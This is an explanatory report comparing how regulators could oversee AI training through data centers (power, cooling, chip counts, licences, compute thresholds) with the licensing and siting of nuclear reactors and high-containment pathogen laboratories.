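# What data centers show from outside: facility signatures and AI oversight, compared with nuclear plants and high-containment laboratories

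## What a facility gives a regulator to observe

Companies train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centers, which are big buildings, or groups of buildings, full of specialized chips. Facility-based oversight is the attempt to supervise this training through the buildings, using licences, permits, power records, satellite images and inspections. Governments already supervise nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens partly in this way.

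AI data centers run two kinds of computation. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a single training run lasts from hours to months. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Regulators who worry about very capable models want to know who is training them, but the computation is electrical switching inside chips, which isn't visible from outside the building. Even inside, a server hall looks much the same whatever software is running.

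Oversight under the European Union's AI Act depends heavily on what developers report. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes how a developer could evade this duty by reporting less computation than it used or by not reporting the run at all. A regulator can check for under-reporting by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the size of the model, although the two can differ by a factor of two even when the reporting is honest. This check doesn't work if the developer reports nothing. One remedy the study discusses is a map of large computing clusters and their owners, since few organizations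 have the equipment for such a run.

### Physical points of control

A physical point of control is something that an activity requires and an authority can find, count or withhold. A scarce item has to be bought from one of a few sellers, a bulky one needs land and a building, and a hazardous one needs shielding, guards or special waste handling. Each of these requirements leaves traces that an outsider can check without asking the people inside what they are doing.

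*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) applied the idea to data centers, as a way to estimate and monitor what different actors can compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why hardware is easier to regulate than AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms. Once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Chips are physical objects, so a chip that is busy with one user's work is not free for another's, and whoever holds it can shut others out by disconnecting it. An inspector can also count chips and look up their speed. In the paper's terms, computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Its supply chain is also very concentrated, which matters more for tracking chips than for watching buildings.

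An AI data center also needs electricity to run. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that an operator can therefore prove its chips are not training anything by unplugging the site from its main and backup power supplies. Outsiders could probably confirm this from the site's power draw, without touching a computer, as long as they also know what generators are on the premises.

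Reactors and high-containment laboratories also have points of control, though of different kinds. A reactor needs nuclear material and a way to shed heat. A typical nuclear power plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity and must release the rest into a river, the sea or the air. Its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. Nuclear material is scarce, and instruments can detect its radiation. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, rely largely on accounts of where that material is.

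A high-containment laboratory works with dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of protection. The pathogens are hard to control directly because they fit in a vial and a small sample can be grown into a large one. Containment takes up more space, since it requires sealed rooms, air pressure lower than in the corridors outside, filtered exhaust and waste treatment. But containment is there to protect the staff and neighbors, and a reckless or secretive group could leave it out because the organism grows without it. Since a power reactor can't run without cooling or a chip without current, the absence of a specialized building is weaker evidence that no such work is happening in biology than in the other two fields.

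Sastry and colleagues compare AI training with uranium enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium usable in a reactor or a bomb. Both require expensive equipment and make a product with peaceful and harmful uses. They acknowledge that the comparison is inexact. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that does the enriching, and data corresponds to uranium, but nobody can ration data. Nuclear inspectors follow the uranium, while data center inspectors have to count the chips, which, unlike uranium, emit no radiation.

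Monitoring the facility leaves a bigger gap after training, because theft or a careless release can put the finished model in other hands, and a single copy then runs on perhaps a few dozen chips. In this respect a model resembles a pathogen sample more than a fuel rod. Regulators can therefore use the building to control the making of a very large model, but it gives them little control over what people later do with it.

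The case also depends on the sites being large. Better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken it, and Sastry and colleagues raised both possibilities in 2024. So far, though, the largest sites have become more conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that use up to dozens of megawatts (MW). By late 2026, the largest site known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers from public evidence, had computing equipment with a capacity of 1,037 MW.

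### From the grid connection to the chip

An AI data center draws electricity at high voltage and releases it as heat, and most of the equipment on the site either supplies the power or removes the heat.

A power line from the grid ends at an outdoor substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Some sites also have behind-the-meter power, which the operator generates on site and which doesn't pass through the utility's meter. Operators often combine the two sources. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives the example of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site for the developer OpenAI, where the plan was to start on gas turbines and add a grid connection as the site grew.

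Current flows from the substation to the switchgear, which can transfer the site from its normal supply to a backup. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply and distribution units to the server hall. The uninterruptible supply is a bank of batteries or similar store that powers the equipment if the grid fails, until the backup takes over. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets reporting rules for data centers, places its two main energy measurements along this route. Operators measure the site's total consumption ahead of the transfer switchgear and the computing equipment's consumption at the uninterruptible supply. The difference is the energy the site uses for everything except computing.

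In the server hall, the chips sit in racks a little over two meters tall. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for one of its standard designs puts four servers of eight chips each in a rack, for a total of 32. The chips are H100s, the common yardstick for AI hardware. A newer NVIDIA rack holds 72 later-generation chips, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly use around 10 kilowatts. Designers pack AI chips this tightly because the chips must exchange data at great speed, but the tight packing concentrates heat in a very small space.

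Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so a modern AI data center runs liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid carries the heat to a water circuit that leads out of the hall, and the heat is then released outdoors. In one common arrangement, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into a second water circuit, and a cooling tower lets part of that water evaporate. In the other, large fans draw outside air across the chiller's coils, which saves water. Either way, the equipment stands around the building or on its roof, where observers can learn to recognize it.

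The backup generators also stand outside, usually in a row along the building, and most burn diesel. Plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for the developer Anthropic include 238 generators.

A regulator outside a data center can see the equipment that handles power and heat. The chips, the network that connects them and the software they run determine what the site computes, but they are all inside the building.

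### Units of computing and power

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Laws and proposed agreements use the total number of FLOP in a training run as a measure of the model's size, as the AI Act does with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This total is like a distance, and the corresponding speed is FLOP per second, which a site has whether or not anyone is training a model there.

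Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100e as the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100. Epoch AI adds up the peak speeds of all the chips at a site, using the 8-bit number format common in training, and divides the total by the H100's peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The result is a theoretical maximum, since chips run slower on real work.

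A data center's power can be stated as IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment in megawatts (MW), or as total facility power, which adds cooling, power conversion and lighting. For the 96 sites that Epoch AI covered in late 2026, IT power came to 15.1 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW) and total facility power to 19.6, or 1.3 times as much. A site announced as "100 MW" might therefore have 100 MW for its computers or only about 77. Both figures measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

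The ratio between the two figures is the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes two versions. Ordinary PUE divides the energy the whole facility used over some period by the energy its computing equipment used. Peak PUE divides the facility's total power capacity by the capacity of its computing equipment, and it tends to be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

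In its reporting rules, the European Commission distinguishes installed IT power demand from rated IT load. Installed demand is the nominal demand of the equipment in the computer rooms, while rated load is the most that the building's power and cooling systems could support. In a half-empty building, rated load is much higher than installed demand, and the outdoor cooling equipment is better evidence of rated load than of installed demand.

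*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, uses a figure of about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, which is accurate enough for rough estimates. NVIDIA's data support it as a round number. The company's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists a typical draw of 5.6 kW for a board of eight H100s, or 7 MW for 10,000 chips, not counting the rest of the server. NVIDIA specifies elsewhere that a complete eight-chip server draws at most 10.2 kW, or 12.75 MW for 10,000 chips. With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, a facility with 10 MW of computing draws 12 to 14 MW in total.

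The conversion between power and computing speed changes when the chips are not H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, needs about 12.7 MW of IT power for every 10,000 H100 equivalents, while Colossus 2, the Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, needs about 8.5 MW. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but less computing speed.

### Four questions about a site

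*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, two violations that an agreement might have to detect. An unauthorized training run can take place in a data center that is publicly known and complies with the rules. It helps to divide detection into four questions: does the site exist, how large is it, who uses it, and what is it computing?

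Confirming that a facility exists is mostly simple when the site is declared. It is harder when the facility is undeclared, meaning that its operator has not reported it to the authority entitled to know of it. Even with known sites, observers have to agree on what counts as one data center. Epoch AI treats buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center if they lie within roughly 10 kilometers of each other, whether or not a network joins them. The European Commission wants a separate report for every data center on a campus. The same cluster of buildings can therefore be one large site in Epoch AI's count and several smaller ones in the Commission's.

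A data center's size can be measured in megawatts or in H100 equivalents (H100e). Megawatts are closer to what an outsider can observe, and converting them to H100e requires an assumption about which chips are inside.

To identify who uses a data center, a regulator often needs to know about contracts as well as buildings. The company that owns the chips often rents them to another, and one building can serve several tenants. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes doesn't reveal who uses it, because the rental arrangements are often secret. Nuclear reactor operators seldom have such tenants.

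The building reveals least about what the site is computing, which is what the regulator set out to learn. The same chips can train a model or serve customers, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues estimated that most AI computing power went to running models. The two uses have also become harder to distinguish. Erben and colleagues point out that some newer training methods, in which a model produces answers and then learns from them, consist largely of inference-style computation. Variation in power draw is one outward sign that may help identify training, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines this approach.

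Answers to the four questions also go out of date at different speeds. The sites Epoch AI had followed by late 2025 took between one and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power, so an observer who looks every few months will miss little about whether a facility exists or how large it is. The tenant can change with a new contract. An operator can move chips from customer requests to a training run without changing anything outdoors, so an answer about what the facility is computing may be out of date by the next day.

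## Licences to build and operate reactors, laboratories and data centers

A licence applicant tells the regulator where a facility will be, how large it will be and who will run it, and the regulator can refuse the application. The regulator may learn more, depending on what the licence covers. An American reactor licence covers one plant at one site, while a registration for dangerous pathogens covers named organisms in particular rooms. Data centers need several kinds of permit, but none concerns AI, and the AI laws now in force apply to models and the companies that develop them.

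### Reactors

In the United States, building or operating a commercial nuclear power plant requires approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the two-step process, under Part 50 of the agency's regulations, that nearly all the plants now running went through.

The NRC tells applicants that a company first needs a construction permit, which allows it to build the plant but not to operate it. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and financial information. Under the procedure in place in 2020, NRC staff then study the site's geology and surrounding population, the plant's design, its likely behavior in an accident and the emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, also reviews the application, and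 a three-member board holds a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit. In mid-2026, NRC staff recommended a construction permit for a 300 MW reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority plans at Clinch River, according to Nuclear News' *NEPA review changes coming under NRC proposed rule*.

To get an operating licence, the second step, the company submits a final safety analysis that describes the finished design and the operating procedures. This time the NRC holds a hearing only if someone whose interests are at stake asks for one. The NRC can therefore stop a project either before the main construction or before the plant runs.

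Part 52 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1989, merges permission to build and permission to operate into a combined licence. The applicant has to list in advance the inspections and tests it will carry out during construction and the results that will count as a pass. The NRC lets the plant operate only after verifying that it has passed them all. The agency publishes a notice at least 180 days before fuel is due to be loaded, and opponents can then get a hearing only by showing that the plant has not met or will not meet the criteria. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, were licensed this way.

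An applicant can also settle some issues before applying for the combined licence. An early site permit, valid for 10 to 20 years, approves a location before the applicant has chosen a specific design. The applicant must still state the number, type and power level of the planned reactors and their maximum discharges. A design certification, valid for 15 years, approves a standard design without reference to a site.

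An unlicensed reactor would break the Atomic Energy Act, and its owner would also struggle to buy fuel. NRC regulations require a licensed supplier of enriched uranium to check, before any transfer, that the buyer's licence covers the type and quantity.

These procedures are changing quickly. In Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (quoted in K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A third route, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Part 50 assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. The NRC (2026) says they no longer need to under Part 53. Part 53 is optional, and Parts 50 and 52 remain available (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

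In July 2026, the NRC proposed a larger package that would change when a developer needs permission. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), a developer could start building parts of the plant that have little effect on safety as soon as the NRC formally accepted its application for review. It would need specific approval only for structures whose construction could affect a safety function. The NRC would still know of the project before building began, because the developer would have to apply first.

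By October 22 the NRC had finalized only one major change to its reactor regulations under the order, a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. Two more rules followed within weeks. One sets schedules meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year, and Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) says it leaves the standards for obtaining a licence unchanged. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes the other, which concentrates the Advisory Committee's work on novel or safety-significant issues. Power reactors still need a licence, though the review is getting faster and in places narrower.

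### Laboratories

For laboratories, US federal law regulates the possession of particular organisms. The departments of health and agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which lists dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Nobody may possess, use or transfer one without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies.

The regulation, eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, limits the certificate to specific agents and activities at one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings. The certificate lasts for three years at most. A laboratory that wants to add an agent or start a new kind of work has to apply for an amendment and wait for approval.

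The program also requires each laboratory to name a Responsible Official. The Attorney General's office carries out a security risk assessment of that person, the organization and anyone who owns or controls it. A person counts as controlling a company if they own half of it or manage its work with select agents. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from the assessments of the organization and its owners, but not from that of the Responsible Official. Staff who will have access to the agents also need clearance.

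Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. A laboratory also needs approval before another laboratory may send it an agent, so the authorities can withhold agents as they can withhold reactor fuel. The control is weaker for agents because many of these organisms also exist in nature.

A laboratory that holds no listed agent is outside the select agent program, even if it has elaborate containment. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, the federal handbook that defines the four biosafety levels, is guidance, not law, and each institution decides which level a project needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) finds that, beyond the select agent rules, no overarching federal law with legal penalties covers laboratory safety.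 Most other federal requirements are conditions of federal grants or contracts, so they generally don't apply to privately funded research.

For example, laboratories usually grow the bacterium that causes tuberculosis at biosafety level 3, but it isn't a select agent. A company that grew it with its own money could therefore run a high-containment laboratory without a federal licence for the laboratory. The company might still need a permit to import a sample or have duties under state law.

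As a result, the government has a good count of only some of these laboratories. In 2022 the program had registered 187 entities with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4 laboratories. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported in 2007 that high-containment laboratories were increasing in number across the country and that much less was known about growth outside the program. The number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from five before 2001 to 15, including at least one still in planning.

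US policy has since changed, but the change works mainly through funding. President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 on biological research in May 2025, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on July 28, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which enhances an organism in ways that could cause serious harm. Projects that might fall into this category can still get funding after extra review, including by an independent body outside the funding agency, according to Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain of Function Research*.

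The policy also changes what sets off a review. Earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new approach looks at the possible consequences of the research, according to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A scientist can therefore no longer avoid review by choosing an unlisted organism, but the policy still leaves a gap for privately funded research. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy is not a universal ban and that stopping all such research would take a new statute. The 2025 order did call for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

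Canada bases its licensing on the organism, regardless of who funds the work. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, anyone who works with a human pathogen in risk groups 2, 3 or 4 needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, with some exemptions. Risk group 2 includes common causes of food poisoning, so the requirement extends far beyond high-containment laboratories. The company with the tuberculosis cultures would need a licence in Canada. Staff also need security clearances to work with a shorter list of organisms that could be used as weapons.

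The United Kingdom regulates laboratories through separate notifications, consents and licences instead of a single laboratory licence. Employers must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator, before first using a pathogen from hazard groups 2 to 4 at a site. Riskier work with genetically modified organisms needs the regulator's written consent, and certain animal pathogens need a licence. A 2001 anti-terrorism law also requires a building's occupier to notify the Home Secretary before keeping listed pathogens there. As in Canada, these duties apply to both private and public laboratories. The British and Canadian rules show that the American gap results from a choice about what the law covers, not from the nature of laboratories.

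### Data centers

A company that builds an AI data center usually needs planning permission, air permits for its generators and a connection to the grid, as it would for a building full of ordinary web servers. No jurisdiction appears to license data centers based on how much AI computing they can do. China requires a telecommunications licence from companies that sell data center services, but that licence covers the hosting business, not the training of models.

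US export controls come closest to such a licence. Exporters need government permission to send advanced AI chips to many countries, which gives the United States some influence over foreign data centers that want them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department created a "validated end user" status for data centers abroad. Operators applying for it had to describe their sites, site security and customers, and agree to on-site reviews. A committee from several federal departments decided on applications. Approved operators could receive chips at their listed sites without a separate licence for each shipment.

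A foreign data center without this status could still operate legally, but its suppliers had to seek licences one by one, and the United States could refuse them. In January 2025 the department built the idea into a much broader system that limited chip exports to most countries, and in May it announced that it would rescind that system. The approach resembles the control of reactor fuel, because in both cases the government withholds an input that it can trace to a few suppliers. It can't stop a site from using chips it already has or can get from outside American control.

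Export approval also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, which hold an estimated 54 percent of the world's computing capacity. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from an industry research firm. A government can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over its territory, so it could impose duties on the companies that operate data centers, such as keeping records of large customers or cutting off a customer that broke the rules.

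To estimate how far duties on American operators would reach, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value, used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 percent. These estimates are rough because more than half of the projects had no identified operator and public information on Chinese sites is scarce. Still, such duties could cover a large share of foreign AI capacity, including chips that are already installed and that a new export licence could not cover.

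### Laws that apply to models and developers

The two best-known legal thresholds for AI training apply to models, wherever the developer trains them. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute or will do so. The developer can argue that the model is nevertheless not especially capable, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for the same oversight. The developer of a model under this oversight must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act doesn't require a permit for that infrastructure.

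California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and must tell a state office about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Moving training from one data center to another would not change a developer's duties under either law. Neither law requires data center owners to tell the authorities that their facilities could host a run of this size.

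The United States briefly had such a duty under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order called on companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They were also to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data center that had a sufficiently fast internal network and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. About 50,000 H100 chips would reach that speed at their 8-bit peak. Companies had to report but didn't have to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a rule for regular reporting.

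Congress is now considering stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and create a power to block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

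Approval under the MONITOR Act would come at about the same stage as a reactor's operating licence, and there would be no equivalent of the construction permit. The regulator could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer would already have trained it and could use it internally, and a thief could copy it. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI draft, would be more likely to learn about a training run while it was under way.

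### Proposed licences and their thresholds

Some researchers want approval to come before training. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the example of an agreement among the leading AI countries that would require an independent safety auditor to approve high-risk training runs in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four include approval by an authority before training starts. Two of these four, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would also license developers or users.

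Four of the eight proposals set numerical thresholds. They are Miotti's, Aguirre's, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) for a "pause button". Most require a licence or monitoring for activities above a lower threshold and forbid those above a higher one. The table gives the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten collected, with speeds converted into the equivalent number of H100s running at their peak 8-bit speed.

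| Proposal | Training needs a licence or monitoring above | Training forbidden above | Computing speed needs a licence or monitoring above | Computing speed forbidden above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second, about 50 H100s (licence) | 10^19 FLOP per second, about 5,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second, about 500 H100s (licence) | 10^20 FLOP per second, about 50,000 H100s |
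| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s (monitoring) | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |

The training thresholds are of little use to an inspector who can see only the hardware, because a small cluster can reach a large total if it runs for long enough. The speed thresholds describe equipment, which an inspector can count, but they are very low by industry standards. In NVIDIA's standard design with 32 chips to a rack, 50 H100s fill less than two racks, and 16 fill half of one. By the rule of thumb of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, the two upper speed thresholds correspond to about 5 MW and 50 MW. The larger figure is about a twentieth of the largest known site's capacity.

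A law would therefore have to specify whether the speed limits apply to whole sites, to each cluster or to each running AI system. If they covered whole sites, both upper limits would forbid the largest data centers that exist today. If they covered each cluster or running system, a very large site could comply by dividing its chips among many users, and the regulator would have to examine the network and customer contracts to learn how the chips were divided. The law would also have to specify the number format. An H100 works half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so a limit could allow twice as many chips if it were measured in 16-bit operations.

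### What a data center licence could attach to

The main objection to copying nuclear licensing is that a data center has no fixed purpose. The NRC can judge a reactor before construction because the reactor's design largely determines what it will do for decades. A data center's design determines much less, so a regulator that licensed a site that served customers could infer little from the licence about the site's work a year later.

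A power reactor also has a second possible use, which narrows the difference. Its uranium fuel produces plutonium as it runs, and plutonium can be used in weapons. Nuclear oversight therefore includes tracking the material as well as licensing the plant. Baker lists the need to verify a country's inventory of dual-use items as a likely similarity between nuclear and AI agreements. On this view, controlling nuclear material is a better model for AI than licensing plants, with chips in the place of uranium.

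The difference in where harm occurs is harder to overcome. Much of the NRC's review concerns the people who live near the plant, so it covers earthquakes, the surrounding population and emergency plans. Harm from a laboratory leak also starts at the site, even if an infection then spreads. A dangerous AI model could cause harm wherever someone can reach it over a network, so a remote location wouldn't make it safer. Apart from building security, most of a reactor's site review would therefore serve no purpose in an AI licence.

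A licence could instead cover the quantity of chips. It would allow the holder to keep up to a certain number of H100 equivalents at a certain address, whatever it used them for, and the regulator would know where the chips were and who was responsible for them. The select agent program is a precedent, since it requires registration for possession alone and exempts small amounts of some toxins. The chip licence could also carry conditions about use, such as a duty to name large customers or to get approval for training runs above a threshold.

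A government could enforce licensing by making chip sellers check a buyer's licence before delivery, as sellers of reactor fuel must. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so the government would have few sellers to supervise at the start of the supply chain, but many more in the resale market. Chips already in use would need a different approach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect declarations at the start of an agreement to cover most existing capacity, and seven of the eight proposals they compared include a registry of chip locations.

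Remote access is a problem for licensing data centers but not laboratories. A scientist who works with a select agent has to enter the registered room, so the program can clear everyone with access. The users of a data center may never visit it, and its staff may not know what the chips are computing. A chip licence would therefore need rules about customers as well as the building. Miotti and Al Ramiah both propose requiring companies that rent out computing power to verify who their customers are.

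A company could also avoid a limit of 5,000 chips by putting 4,900 in each of several buildings or by dividing them among subsidiaries. The select agent rules include a test of who owns or controls an organization, and a regulator could use a similar test to add up all the chips under common control. The regulator would still have to decide whether chips in different cities count as one cluster, which would depend on whether their owner could use them together for one training run.

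A low threshold would also cover a great many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from *Compute at Scale* that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of power. For sites above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these hold no AI chips, but a regulator would have to find out which ones do. By comparison, the NRC oversees fewer than a hundred operating power reactors. As algorithms improve, the threshold would have to fall, which would add still more sites.

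A licence could also be built into the chip itself. Three of the eight proposals include what Koopmanschap and Barten call firmware-based offline licensing. The chip's built-in software requires an authorization code that expires after a certain amount of use, and the owner needs a new code to keep the chip working normally. A regulator could then refuse renewal to an unlicensed site without sending anyone there, as long as the owner couldn't bypass the software. Chips without this feature would need another form of control.

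Baker's history of nuclear verification suggests starting with something more modest. All the strongest verification systems he studied grew out of weaker ones. Inspections under the nonproliferation regime at first covered only research reactors, and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Nearly all states also agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, despite worries about secrecy. A comparable first step for data centers would be to require the largest sites to be registered, along with their chip counts and operators. The reporting requirement in the 2023 executive order came close to this, and a government could revive it without first deciding which training runs to allow.

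## Siting rules and construction permits

A developer needs approval for the site as well as the activity, and often needs the site approval first. For a reactor, the siting review is part of federal licensing and focuses on how an accident would affect people nearby. The United States has no general siting rule for high-containment laboratories, but in two disputed projects Congress and the courts forced a closer review of how a pathogen might escape. Data center developers deal mostly with local and state officials, who ask about land, noise, water and exhaust.

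### Reactors

Part 100 of the NRC's regulations sets the siting criteria for American reactors. The applicant draws two zones around the proposed reactor. The operator must have the authority to keep everyone out of the inner zone, called the exclusion area. The low population zone surrounds it and must have few enough residents that officials could protect them in an accident.

To size the zones, the applicant assumes that the core melts and releases radioactive material inside the containment building, then calculates how much would leak and where the local weather would carry it. A person at the edge of the exclusion area may receive at most 25 rem in the worst two hours, about 40 times the average American's yearly dose from all sources. The same limit applies at the outer edge of the low population zone over the whole time the plume takes to pass. The nearest town of more than about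 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge. The calculated doses depend on the reactor's power and containment as well as the location, so an applicant can't show that a site is suitable without disclosing roughly what it will build there.

The applicant must also look for faults and estimate the strongest shaking the plant has to withstand while still shutting down safely. In the early 1960s, Pacific Gas and Electric dug a pit for a reactor at Bodega Head, north of San Francisco, and geologists found a fault running through it. The company gave up the project in 1964, after federal regulatory staff concluded the site was unsuitable.

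Emergency plans for a large reactor cover a zone of about 10 miles for evacuation or shelter and one of about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. Since 2023 the NRC has let developers of small reactors propose smaller zones. These plans depend on cooperation from local governments. Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island, never entered commercial service, largely because Suffolk County decided in 1983 that its residents could not evacuate in time and refused to take part in the planning.

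The National Environmental Policy Act (1970) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. For a new power reactor, the NRC has normally written an environmental impact statement that compares the site with alternatives, and has asked the public to comment on a draft before the hearing. President Trump's 2025 order to revise NRC rules covers these reviews, so the details may change. Even a shorter review would put the reactor's location, type, power and operator on public file, so outside observers would not have to infer them from photographs.

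### Laboratories

The National Environmental Policy Act also applies to laboratories that the federal government builds or pays for. A company that builds a laboratory with its own money may need little more than local zoning and building permits, although some cities have their own rules.

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Manhattan, Kansas, is a federal laboratory for animal diseases. It replaces one on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, where the government had studied foot-and-mouth disease since the 1950s. The disease rarely affects people but spreads easily among cattle and pigs, and Kansas is a major cattle state. When the Department of Homeland Security chose the Kansas site, GAO found that the department's evidence did not support its conclusion that the work would be as safe on the mainland. Congress then withheld construction money until the department had assessed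 the risk at that site and the National Research Council, a body of independent scientists, had reviewed the assessment.

The council's 2010 review concluded from the department's figures that there was a nearly 70 percent chance of foot-and-mouth virus escaping and causing an infection outside the laboratory during its planned 50-year life. The department had not drawn this conclusion itself. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 2.4 percent a year. The department estimated that an outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion.

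The department changed the design and published a new assessment in 2012 that put the 50-year risk at 0.11 percent, more than 600 times lower than its earlier estimate. The council agreed that the design had improved but found the new estimate too optimistic, partly because of how it handled human error. The laboratory opened in 2023. A siting review can force a developer to improve a building, as this one did, but two estimates so far apart are weak support for any particular level of risk.

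In the second dispute, the review came after much of the laboratory had been built. In 2003 Boston University won federal funding for a laboratory with BSL-4 rooms in a dense part of the city. Massachusetts approved the laboratory's environmental report the next year, and residents sued. A state judge ruled in 2006 that the approval was arbitrary because the report had not analyzed the escape of a contagious pathogen or considered less crowded sites. The state's highest court agreed in 2007. That year a National Research Council committee also judged a further federal risk study "not sound and credible."

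The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the building, did a new risk assessment. The final version, in 2012, modeled accidents and attacks involving 13 pathogens and compared the Boston site with a suburban and a rural one. It found the risk to the public very low at all three. State and federal judges accepted the assessment. The Boston Public Health Commission, which requires its own permit for such laboratories, approved BSL-4 work in December 2017, about nine years after the building was finished.

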